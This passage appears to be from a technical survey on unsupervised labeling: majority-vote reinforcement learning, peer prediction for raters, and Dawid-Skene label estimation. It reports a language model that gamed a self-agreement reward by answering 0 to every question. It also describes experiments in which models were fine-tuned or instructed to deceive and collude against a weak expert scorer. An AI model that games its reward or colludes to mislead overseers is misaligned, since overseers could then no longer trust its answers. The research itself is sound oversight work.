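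Their own experiments also collapsed at times. They gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model 100 GSM8K questions and repeatedly had it replace its answers after reading some of its other answers. In early runs, the answers sometimes converged on a narrow set that was coherent but often wrong. They reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original predictions.

Over 100 seeds with this change, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, so runs ended about ten points below their peak on average. Some of that gap comes from picking the best of 40 noisy rounds. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, but this requires some way of measuring accuracy, as did Shrivastava and colleagues' Alpaca run.

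Coherence did help in another test by Qiu and colleagues. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them directly. But the honest solutions scored higher when the score measured how much reading related solutions helped the model predict each one. Qiu and colleagues note that GPT-5 produced the deception on request, so naturally occurring or trained deception might look different.

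### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Unlike a label search, *reinforcement learning* changes the language model, by raising the probability of outputs that earn a reward. If nobody can check the answers, a designer can have the model answer each question several times and reward the most common answer.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, training with this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong.

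Collapse can look like progress. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions the right answer is the model's most common one, and the model gives it 40% of the time. On the other 40, a wrong answer is more common, and the model gives the right one 10% of the time. Accuracy starts at 28%. Training the model until it always gives the majority answer raises accuracy to 60%, because it then gets the 60 questions right every time and the other 40 wrong every time. The gain is real, but the model no longer produces the right answers to those 40, so sampling more answers will not find them.

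*From the Inside Out* (2026) measured agreement among answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Agreement rose much faster when the reward came from a vote than when it came from the correct answers, but the extra agreement did not make the model more accurate.

A model can also maximize the reward in a simpler way, by giving the same answer to every question, because the reward doesn't compare answers across questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model did this after 846 training steps on science questions. The model worked out 68.4 grams for a question about making a sugar solution and the correct formula for one about the top speed of a wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. Each 0 earned the maximum reward of 1.0 because every other attempt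 at the same question had also ended in 0.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in majority-vote training, where the model improves at first and then collapses as it learns to exploit the votes. One safeguard, TTRL-Guard, tries to detect when right answers are disappearing from the votes and steps in before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey notes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites three reports of collapse, including the one the survey draws on, and investigates when a vote can replace checking the answers.

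Some of the early gains may come from benchmark data that leaked into the training of Qwen models. Wen and colleagues point to evidence of this leak, which lets even random rewards raise the models' scores, and say that Llama models don't behave this way. The AIME and science experiments both used Qwen models, so a rise in accuracy at the start of such a run would be weak evidence that the model was learning from the votes.

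Designers also reward a model's confidence directly, for instance by lowering the entropy of its answers. This reward includes the "firm" half of Bridle and colleagues' "firm but fair" criterion but omits the "fair" half, so a model that gives the same answer to every question with certainty earns the full reward. Adding a term that rewards variety across questions would restore the "fair" half. This requires less knowledge here than in clustering because a hundred unrelated science problems seldom share one answer, so the designer doesn't have to know how common each answer should be.

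The same fact makes it possible to check for collapse without correct answers, by measuring how often the most common final answer appears across different questions. In the science run, zeros would push that share toward 100%. Yes-no questions are harder to check this way, because a large share of "Yes" may be right. The check also misses a model that has converged on a different wrong answer for each question, since its answers vary as much as the right ones would.

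## Rewarding agreement between raters without rewarding empty agreement

A vote among a language model's own answers rewards only agreement. People who pay human raters faced this problem earlier. A teacher may have students grade one another's essays, or a website may hire strangers to flag offensive pictures, and neither can check every report. Peer prediction takes less work because it compares the reports with one another, but its payments have to encourage honest reports from people who know the payment rule and can respond to it.

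### Paying raters who match

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) defines a rater's score under *output agreement*, the simplest payment, as the share of questions on which she agrees with another rater. Suppose half the essays are good and half are bad, and two raters each judge an essay correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both report honestly, they agree on 68% of the essays, since both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both write "good" on every essay, they agree on 100%.

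Honest reporting and always writing "good" are both *equilibria*, meaning that no rater can earn more by changing only her own behaviour. If a rater thinks an essay is good and expects the other to report honestly, she has a 68% chance of matching with "good" and a 32% chance with "bad". If she expects the other to write "good" every time, she can only lose by writing something else. But the empty equilibrium, in which both always write "good", pays more and doesn't require reading the essays.

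If one answer is much more common than the others, honest reporting may not be an equilibrium. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so paying her to match that buyer's rating gives her a reason to hide her complaint.

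### Paying for a good prediction

In a 2005 article, Miller and colleagues proposed a payment that removes this reason to misreport. In their worked example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A rater likes it 85% of the time if it is high and 45% of the time if it is low, so 65% of raters like it overall. By Bayes' rule, the next rater will like it with probability 0.71 if the first rater liked it and 0.54 if the first rater disliked it. Output agreement would therefore lead a rater who disliked the product to claim that she liked it.

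Under their method, the rater reports only whether she liked the product. The designer works out what her report implies about another rater, the *reference rater*, and pays her according to how well that forecast turns out. One suitable payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the reference rater's actual report:

| Her report | Reference rater "liked" | Reference rater "disliked" |
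|---|---|---|
| "Liked" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Disliked" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

A rater who disliked the product expects a payment of −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, in which any lie lowers a rater's average payment when the others report honestly. The theorem assumes that raters care only about their average payment, that they and the designer agree on all the probabilities, and that raters with different experiences would make different forecasts. The designer can add a constant to make the payments positive, and can scale them up to make forming an opinion worth the effort.

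The table also has two empty equilibria. If everyone says "liked", each rater gets −0.34, and anyone who deviates gets −0.62. If everyone says "disliked", each gets −0.77, and a deviator gets −1.24. Honest reports average −0.63, so the raters do best by all claiming to like every product. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016), the honest equilibrium typically isn't the one with the highest payoff in this method.

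Miller and colleagues recognized that raters could collude and suggested making each rater pay for another rater's reward, so that the payments sum to zero. Raters who all say "liked" then gain nothing on average, but neither do honest raters, and the colluders avoid the effort of trying the product. Miller and colleagues also suggested choosing the reference rater at random after the reports are in, but this doesn't help when every possible reference rater gives the same report.

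The method also requires the designer to know the probabilities. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by also asking each rater to predict what the others will say. Honest reporting is its highest-reward equilibrium, but this is guaranteed only with a very large number of raters per question. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that in a later version for small groups, constant reports earn the highest possible reward.

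In 2009, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings showed that if a payment compares a rater with only one other rater, at least one equilibrium in which everyone always says the same thing will pay more than honesty. With four or more raters and payments that depend on everyone's reports, the designer can remove these equilibria or make them pay less than honesty, for example by paying most to a rater who agrees with the majority but not with everybody. Other empty equilibria may remain, such as one in which three raters always say "good" and the fourth always says "bad".

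### Subtracting the agreement that chance explains

Dasgupta and Ghosh used the fact that most raters judge many items. Suppose that two raters share one essay and that each has also graded essays the other hasn't seen. Their reports on the unshared essays show how often the two would match if neither report had anything to do with the essay. Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract this from the reward:

payment = (1 if the reports match, otherwise 0) − Σ F₁(s)F₂(s)

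where F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of the unshared essays on which each rater gave the report s, and the sum runs over the possible reports. The table shows the average payment to the two raters who are right 80% of the time.

| What the raters do | Match on a shared essay | Subtracted | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
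| Both say "good" at random, nine times in ten | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One honest, one says the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that raters earn no more in any other equilibrium, even if they randomize or treat different tasks differently. They assume that there are two possible answers, that a rater who makes an effort is right at least half the time, and that one who makes no effort can only guess.

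The payment still gives nothing for empty agreement when the classes are uneven, but honest raters earn less. If a share s of the essays is good and both raters are right with probability a, honest raters earn 2s(1 − s)(2a − 1)² on average. For raters who are right 80% of the time, this falls from 0.18 at 50/50 to 0.065 at 90/10 and 0.007 at 99/1. At 90/10, a rater who says "good" to everything matches an honest partner 74% of the time instead of 68%, but the amount subtracted also rises to 0.74, so she earns nothing on average. At 99/1, the designer would have to pay about 25 times as much per point to reward reading as much as at 50/50.

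When there are more than two possible answers, rewarding exact matches can go wrong. Suppose two raters give essays a grade of A, B or C, and often confuse A with B. The table shows how often each pair of grades occurs when both raters are honest.

| | Second rater A | Second rater B | Second rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater A | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| First rater B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
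| First rater C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Paying raters for how much more often they match than chance predicts can reward them for throwing information away. For example, honest raters who match 60% of the time, and would match 34% of the time by chance, earn 0.26. If they agree to write A whenever they mean B, they match 84% of the time against 52% by chance and earn 0.32, even though their labels no longer distinguish A from B.

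The *correlated agreement* mechanism in Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, fixes this by rewarding any pair of grades that occurs together more often than chance would produce. Here an A paired with a B is rewarded, because the pair occurs 12% of the time and chance predicts 9%. Honest raters now earn 0.32, and so do raters who merge A and B. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more than honesty in equilibrium and that honesty earns strictly more than any strategy that ignores the items. They call this property *informed truthfulness*, and it allows ties like this one. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition for strict truthfulness, that no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. A and B have the same pattern here, so the condition fails.

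The designer has to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, but not how strongly. A designer who doesn't know this can estimate it from the reports on many tasks, though the guarantee is then slightly weaker.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes how Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck generalize these payments by paying each rater for the mutual information between her reports and another rater's. Constant reports earn nothing, as in Ji and colleagues' clustering objective, and a rater can't increase the mutual information by altering or blurring her own reports. Honesty is therefore optimal however the answers are correlated, provided that there are enough similar tasks to estimate the mutual information. For the two honest raters with 80% accuracy, it is about 0.10 bits per essay. Correlated agreement fits the same scheme with a different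 measure of dependence, half the total absolute gap between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur by chance. This measure is 0.18 for the two-answer example and 0.32 for the three grades.

### Why honesty wins only up to a relabeling

Raters who always say the opposite of what they think also earn 0.18. No choice of formula can remove this tie if the designer sees only the reports and doesn't know how common good essays are. Consider two piles of essays:

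- In pile 1, 60% of the essays are good.
- In pile 2, 40% are good.

If raters reverse their reports on pile 1, the designer sees what honest raters would report on pile 2, so the payments are the same. The converse also holds. Now suppose that honesty paid strictly more than reversal on both piles. Honesty on pile 1 would pay more than reversal on pile 1, which pays the same as honesty on pile 2, which pays more than reversal on pile 2, which pays the same as honesty on pile 1. Honesty on pile 1 would then pay more than itself. (The argument needs raters who are equally accurate on good and bad essays, as in the example.)

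With more classes, any permutation of the names creates the same tie, so the most a scheme can guarantee is that honesty scores at least as high as any other strategy and strictly higher than all of them except a relabeling. Knowing the class shares can break the tie. In Miller and colleagues' example, all raters reversing their reports isn't an equilibrium, because the designer expects 65% of raters to like the product. But if the shares are equal and raters make both kinds of mistake equally often, the tie remains.

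Human raters have little reason to reverse their reports, since reversing takes as much work as honesty, pays the same and requires everyone to do it at once. A probe or clustering program has no similar tendency toward honest reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a little outside information is enough to rule out reversal among human raters. If each task has any chance, however small, of being judged by a trusted rater who is right more than half the time, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the designer doesn't know who the trusted raters are.

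### What paid participants do

The theorems show which equilibria exist, but not which one people will choose. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with about 2,000 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each player imagined being a child on Halloween who receives a candy from a house of type A or type B. The two types were equally likely. M&M's made up 20% of the candies at A and 70% at B, and the rest were gummy bears. The player secretly saw one candy and then claimed to have received one kind or the other. A clown paid the players according to their claims.

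Four versions used Jurca and Faltings's payments. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. Players saw a summary of the others' past claims but could not communicate.

| Payment rule | Honest equilibrium pays | All-same equilibrium pays | Games that ended all-same | Games that ended honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on M&M's | 5% or less |
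| Matching pays the same for both | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| All-same is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | – | – | None |
| All-same pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, the share of games in the M&M's equilibrium began at 8%, so players learned to coordinate just by watching one another's claims. Under the other rules, removing the empty equilibrium or making it unprofitable stopped people from choosing it but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because the rule was too complicated to work out.

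In a fifth version, each player played alone and received $0.90 a round whatever he claimed. Two thirds of these players were honest throughout, compared with 15% to 20% under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. They also used a statistical model to infer players' strategies, and one strategy under flat pay was to almost always name the candy the player had not received, so at least some people reverse their reports.

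Playing 20 rounds with the same partners makes collusion easier than it would be for students whose graders change with every essay, so the experiment is a severe test in that respect. It is an easy test of effort, though, because the players saw their candy without having to work for it. The experiment therefore can't show whether payments get people to do careful work, which is what a teacher would mainly pay for. It also didn't include the multi-task payments.

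Other evidence is more favorable to peer prediction. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) describes an online polling platform where peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) mentions the practical success of the ESP Game, in which two strangers look at the same picture and score when they type the same word. Agreeing on a word in advance would defeat that game too, but the partners can't talk to each other.

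### Raters who share a shortcut

The multi-task payments can reward raters who vary their reports but base them on an irrelevant feature. Suppose that half the essays are long and that two raters call every long essay good and every short one bad. They match on every shared essay and would match on 50% by chance, so they earn 0.50 each, nearly three times as much as honest raters. If length is unrelated to quality, they are being paid for reports as uninformative as the labeling by mood described earlier.

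Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, turn this into a general objection. Earlier proofs that honesty pays best assume that each rater has only one piece of information about each item. In practice, raters can also see length, formatting or spelling at a glance. They prove that if a payment uses only the reports, and the designer doesn't know how the raters' information is distributed, there are always settings in which some other equilibrium pays every rater more than honesty does. The designer can't tell the information she wants from other information that raters share.

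Their remedy is to compare some reports with those of a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant. For the essays that the assistant doesn't check, raters can be rewarded either through peer prediction or with a fixed amount that doesn't depend on other raters' reports. They prove that the fixed reward, which is simpler, needs fewer checks than any peer prediction method that they knew of and that their proof could cover.

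For example, suppose a rater receives 1 if her grade is checked and correct, and the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.06. Reading raises her chance of being correct from 50% to 80%.

- With a fixed payment for unchecked essays, reading is worthwhile if the probability of a check, q, satisfies 0.3q ≥ 0.06, so checking 20% of the essays is enough.
- With Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for unchecked essays, honest raters earn 0.8q + 0.18(1 − q) − 0.06 each, and raters who go by length earn 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q). Honesty pays more only if q is above about 61%.

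Reducing the peer payment lowers the second figure, but that figure reaches 20% only when the peer payment is zero. The fixed payment also works whatever the other raters do, so each rater doesn't have to guess what they will do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years of a large class.

The comparison depends on how much the designer worries about raters coordinating. If the raters can be trusted to settle on the honest equilibrium, peer prediction needs no checks in this example, because 0.18 is already enough to make up for the effort of reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh argued in 2013 that random checks waste a great deal of effort at the scale needed for good incentives, but their model contains no shortcut like length. In 2015, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a compromise in which trusted graders check only a top layer of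 students and each lower layer is paid by peer prediction. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, if the students know which layer they are in.

### Language models as raters

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several *participant* models answer the same question, and a separate *expert* model, which may be much weaker, tries to predict one participant's answer from another's. If Aₛ is the answer being scored and Aₜ is another participant's answer, the score is the sum, over the other answers and the experts, of

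log p(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log p(Aₜ)

where p is the probability that the expert gives. An answer scores well if reading it makes the other answers much easier to predict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that honest answers form the best-paid equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs, and that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, as long as there are many varied participants and experts.

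The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. To test training, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 false answers to make it deceptive. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each containing one answer with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but this training recovered most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. Having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well.

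In tests where the aim was to tell honest models from deceptive ones, weaker experts often did better than stronger ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer for itself, whereas a weak one has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. But the scores don't track correctness reliably:

| Size of expert or judge, in billions of parameters | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
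|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The figures are correlations between an answer's score and whether it was correct. Such correlations tend to be low even for good scores, because correctness takes only two values. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen advise choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still uses some labels.

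They also tested collusion by telling one, two or three of four Llama models to deceive. An expert with seven billion parameters penalized a single deceiver, but the deceivers scored higher than the honest models once they made up half the group. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters still favoured honesty with two deceivers and gave mixed results with three. When the test instead compared each model's score with what it would have earned if it alone had switched to deception, honesty scored higher overall for every mix.

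These models lied because they were instructed to, and the theorems cover only a model that deceives alone. Neither the experiments nor the theorems show whether models would learn to collude on an empty answer, but there is reason to worry that they would. Suppose every participant replies "The answer is 0" to every question. An expert might give that reply a probability of 1% at first and 90% after seeing another participant give it, a gain of 4.5 nats. An honest answer that raises the probability of another honest answer from 2% to 40% gains only 3.0 nats. If the expert had learned how the participants reply, it would expect the empty reply from the start and the gain would disappear, but the experts in these experiments were fixed models.

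The training run was unlikely to reveal this problem because its pairs came from answers that models had already written, so the model could not develop a shared empty reply and be rewarded for it. The Qwen model that answered 0 to every science question could, because its training rewarded agreement among newly generated answers. To train a model on peer prediction scores over many rounds, a designer could adapt Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction by replacing log p(Aₜ) with the log-probability of Aₜ after the expert has read the same participant's answer to an unrelated question. Giving the same reply to every question would then earn no reward.

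## Deciding which class is which without known answers

Peer prediction aims to get honest reports from raters. Often the reports already exist, and the task is to work out the right labels from them without knowing which raters are better. Statistical models can estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree. But a panel whose members are right 80, 70 and 60% of the time produces the same agreement rates as one whose members are right 20, 30 and 40% of the time, so choosing between the two takes an extra assumption about the raters or the classes.

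### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard model for patient records, where the patient's true answer may be unavailable. Each item has a hidden true class, and each rater has a table of *error rates*, which gives the probability of every report for every true class. The model assumes *conditional independence*: among items of the same true class, one rater's report carries no information about another's. The probability of the reports y₁, y₂, … on one item is then

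Σ_c π_c · e₁(y₁ | c) · e₂(y₂ | c) · …

where π_c is the share of items in class c and e₁(y₁ | c) is the probability that rater 1 reports y₁ when the true class is c. Multiplying this over all items gives the *likelihood*, a measure of how well the shares and error rates fit the reports.

With K classes, a rater's table has K(K − 1) free numbers, or 20 for five classes. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), this flexibility often leads to overfitting on small datasets. The simplest alternative, the *one-coin model*, gives each rater a single number p, the probability that she is right.

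Dawid and Skene fit the model by *expectation-maximization* (EM), which they call "slow but sure" in their abstract. EM alternates between two steps. The first uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each class for each item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, by counting how often each rater gave each report to items of each class.

The accuracies also determine how to combine the votes. In the one-coin model with two equally common classes, the best weight for a rater's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. For raters who are right 80, 70 and 60% of the time, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The first weight exceeds the sum of the other two, so the best rule is to always follow the first rater, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a majority vote.

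### Why renaming the classes changes nothing

Suppose these three raters call a statement "true", "true" and "false". If half of all statements are true, the probability of these reports is

½ × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.112 + 0.018 = 0.13

If we swap the names of the classes and change the accuracies to 20, 30 and 40%, we get the same two products in the opposite order, so their sum is still 0.13. The sum stays the same for every possible set of reports, so the likelihood is unchanged and no amount of data can distinguish the two solutions.

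Renaming the classes, and relabeling their shares and every rater's error rates to match, only reorders the terms of the sum. K classes can be ordered in K! ways, so each solution is one of K! that fit equally well. That makes 2 solutions for two classes, 6 for three and over 3.6 million for ten.

*Mixture models* have the same symmetry. In these models, each item comes from one of several unseen classes, and each class has its own distribution of measurements. Dawid and Skene's model is a special case in which the measurements are raters' reports, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) points out.

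### Three raters and three agreements

The raters can be labeling rules instead of people. Alexander Ratner and colleagues introduced this approach, called *data programming*, in 2016 and later built the program Snorkel on it. A user writes many easy-to-write but unreliable rules, each of which can label an example or abstain. A statistical model then estimates the rules' accuracies and combines their votes into training labels. To find television interviews with Bernie Sanders, for example, an analyst might write rules that search the captions for his name and run a face detector on the pictures.

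Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, estimate the accuracies with a short calculation instead of an iterative search. Code "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, and let v₁ be rater 1's vote and Y the right answer. The average of v₁Y is her *scaled accuracy*, a₁ = 2p₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Under conditional independence,

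a₁a₂ = average of v₁Y · v₂Y = average of v₁v₂

because Y² = 1. The right-hand side doesn't involve the right answer. It is the share of items on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree, or their *scaled agreement*.

| Raters | Agree on | Scaled agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 56% | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 54% | 0.08 |

Two raters would not be enough, since 0.24 could be 0.6 × 0.4 or 0.8 × 0.3. Three raters give three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that contain a₁ and dividing by the third gives

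a₁² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36

so a₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6. If it is 0.6, then a₂ = 0.4 and a₃ = 0.2, which means accuracies of 80, 70 and 60%. If it is −0.6, the others are −0.4 and −0.2, and the accuracies are 20, 30 and 40%. One sign therefore settles the rest. Fu and colleagues note that knowing whether a single rater is better than chance is enough.

The calculation is sensitive to sampling noise when a rater is weak. With 1,000 items, the scaled agreement of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.03. The estimate for rater 1 would be 88% if the measured agreement were 0.05 and 76% if it were 0.11. In Fu and colleagues' bound on the error, the smallest scaled accuracy appears to the fifth power in the denominator, so the bound is 32 times larger if the weakest rater is 55% accurate instead of 60%. They reduce the noise by taking the mean or median over all possible triplets. Using one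 randomly chosen triplet per source instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

The table compares classifiers trained on three kinds of combined label. The F1 score, here out of 100, is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive examples and labels few negative examples as positive.

| Task | Majority vote | Data programming | Triplet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news articles | 19.3 | 44.7 | 49.6 |
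| Spam among YouTube comments | 88.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment of posts about the weather | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.9 |

Estimating accuracies helped most on the married-couples data, where only 7% of the examples were positive. These results are not completely label-free, because Fu and colleagues chose training settings using a small hand-labeled set and their method takes the class shares from the user.

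### Averaging across mirror images

A statistician who wants one best-fitting solution can use any of the K! namings, so the choice matters little. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015), in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, call it a minor problem for this purpose but a major one for Bayesian inference. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the parameters expressing what is known before seeing the data, and updates it to a *posterior*. The computer usually draws thousands of samples from the posterior and averages them.

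If the prior treats the classes alike, each peak in the posterior has a matching peak for every renaming of the classes. A sampler that moves between these peaks shows *label switching*. With two classes, it spends half its time where rater 1 is right 80% of the time and half where she is right 20% of the time, so her estimated accuracy averages 50%. Every item's probability of being true also averages to one half, as it does when a designer averages training runs without first aligning their labels.

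*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) shows this with measurements of 1,000 crabs. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon took the measurements in the 1890s and suspected that the crabs belonged to two new subspecies, and Karl Pearson fitted a two-class mixture to the data. In a Bayesian version of the mixture, the two classes had the same average posterior mean, and nearly every crab had a probability of about one half of being in class 1.

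A sampler can also hide the problem by not switching between namings. Jasra and colleagues drew 100 points from four well-separated groups and ran a standard sampler for 150,000 steps. It found all four groups but visited only one of the 24 possible ways to name them. A sampler designed to jump between peaks visited 22. They regard reaching every naming as a minimum test of convergence, although other statisticians consider it redundant. Either way, if a sampler never switched namings, its confident probabilities are no evidence that its naming is correct.

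Some questions have answers that don't depend on the names of the classes. For example, we can correctly determine whether two crabs belong to the same class by taking a plain average over the draws.

### Ordering constraints and relabeling

The simplest remedy for label switching is to order the classes by some quantity, for example by calling the class with the smaller mean class 1. This assumes that the quantity differs clearly between the classes. Jasra and colleagues tested this approach on the velocities of 82 galaxies, using six classes. The table gives the estimated means in thousands of kilometres per second.

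| Class | Ordering by mean | Relabeling algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 16.46 | 19.01 |
| 3 | 19.90 | 19.88 |
| 4 | 22.21 | 22.71 |
| 5 | 25.62 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 34.84 | 32.92 |

Classes 4 and 5 have almost the same mean by the second method. Their order probably changes from draw to draw, so the constraint averages draws of different classes. The failure was visible in the distributions for classes 2 and 5, which still had several peaks after ordering. Jasra and colleagues give strong skew as another warning sign. They also point out that a constraint amounts to a different prior, so a badly chosen one changes the conclusions. For data with many measurements per item, they consider a suitable constraint almost impossible to find.

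Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, showed that ordering fails in general and proposed *relabeling algorithms*. The version that Jasra and colleagues describe starts with a table of class probabilities for every item. For each draw, it tries the possible renamings and keeps the one whose probabilities are closest to the table. It then replaces the table with the average of the renamed draws and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Here is a small example with two draws, where each entry is the probability that an item belongs to class 1:

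| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Draw 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average as drawn | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Draw 2 with the names swapped | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average after relabeling | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

After Jasra and colleagues applied the algorithm to the crabs, the class probabilities separated clearly. The R package *label.switching* (2015) offers several such algorithms.

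Relabeling assumes that the draws are renamed copies of one underlying partition. If the data support two different partitions, such as truth and mood in the ten questions, no renaming makes the draws match. Averaging them mixes the two partitions, which would leave some items with probabilities near one half even after relabeling. The procedure can also settle on a poor alignment, so users run it from several starting tables.

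Even a perfect relabeling only makes the draws consistent with one another. Nothing in the table above shows whether class 1 is "true" or "false". Ordering the classes by size does give them meanings, but only if the designer knows which answer is more common, and the ordering is unstable when the classes are nearly equal in size.

### Assuming that raters beat chance

Most rater models rely on an assumption about the raters to decide which class to call "true". Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list three usual assumptions for the one-coin model: every rater is right at least half the time, the raters' average accuracy is at least one half, or one particular rater is right at least half the time. The table applies them to five panels, for a designer who has estimated the accuracies exactly except for the common sign of their differences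 from one half.

| True accuracies of raters 1, 2, 3 | Every rater | Average | Rater 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 70, 60% | Right | Right | Right |
| 90, 45, 45% | Excludes both solutions | Right | Right |
| 40, 70, 80% | Excludes both solutions | Right | Reversed |
| 80, 30, 35% | Excludes both solutions | Reversed | Right |
| 20, 30, 40% | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |

A failure of the strictest assumption is the easiest to detect. If the program can't give a rater an accuracy below one half, the estimate for a rater who is truly below it will tend to be exactly one half. When the average or the single-rater assumption fails, the reversed solution fits the reports perfectly, so no measure of fit reveals the mistake and the only clue comes from outside the model. In the fourth row, the reversed solution gives rater 1 an accuracy of 20%, which should make a designer who knows she is the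 specialist suspicious.

Fu and colleagues use the average assumption. Their program sums the scaled accuracies under each choice of sign and keeps the choice with the non-negative sum. With more than two classes, they take each class in turn against all the others, so the assumption has to hold separately for every class.

Starting EM from the majority vote relies on a similar assumption, that the majority is usually right. The starting point matters because EM converges to a nearby local maximum of the likelihood. If every item starts with a probability of one half, both classes receive identical error rates and the probabilities stay at one half. A random start may lead to either of the two mirror-image solutions. The 2016 analysis of Lloyd's algorithm proves a guarantee for the majority start under Dawid and Skene's model, and the chance that the guarantee fails shrinks exponentially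 as raters are added.

A user can't check this starting point by measuring how often the raters agree with the majority vote. Three raters who are right 80, 70 and 60% of the time agree with the majority on 82, 80 and 74% of the items. Raters who are right 20, 30 and 40% of the time have the same agreement rates, even though their majority is right on only 21% of the items. With three raters and two classes, at least two raters agree with the majority on every item, so the average agreement can't fall below two thirds.

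### What a prior can contribute

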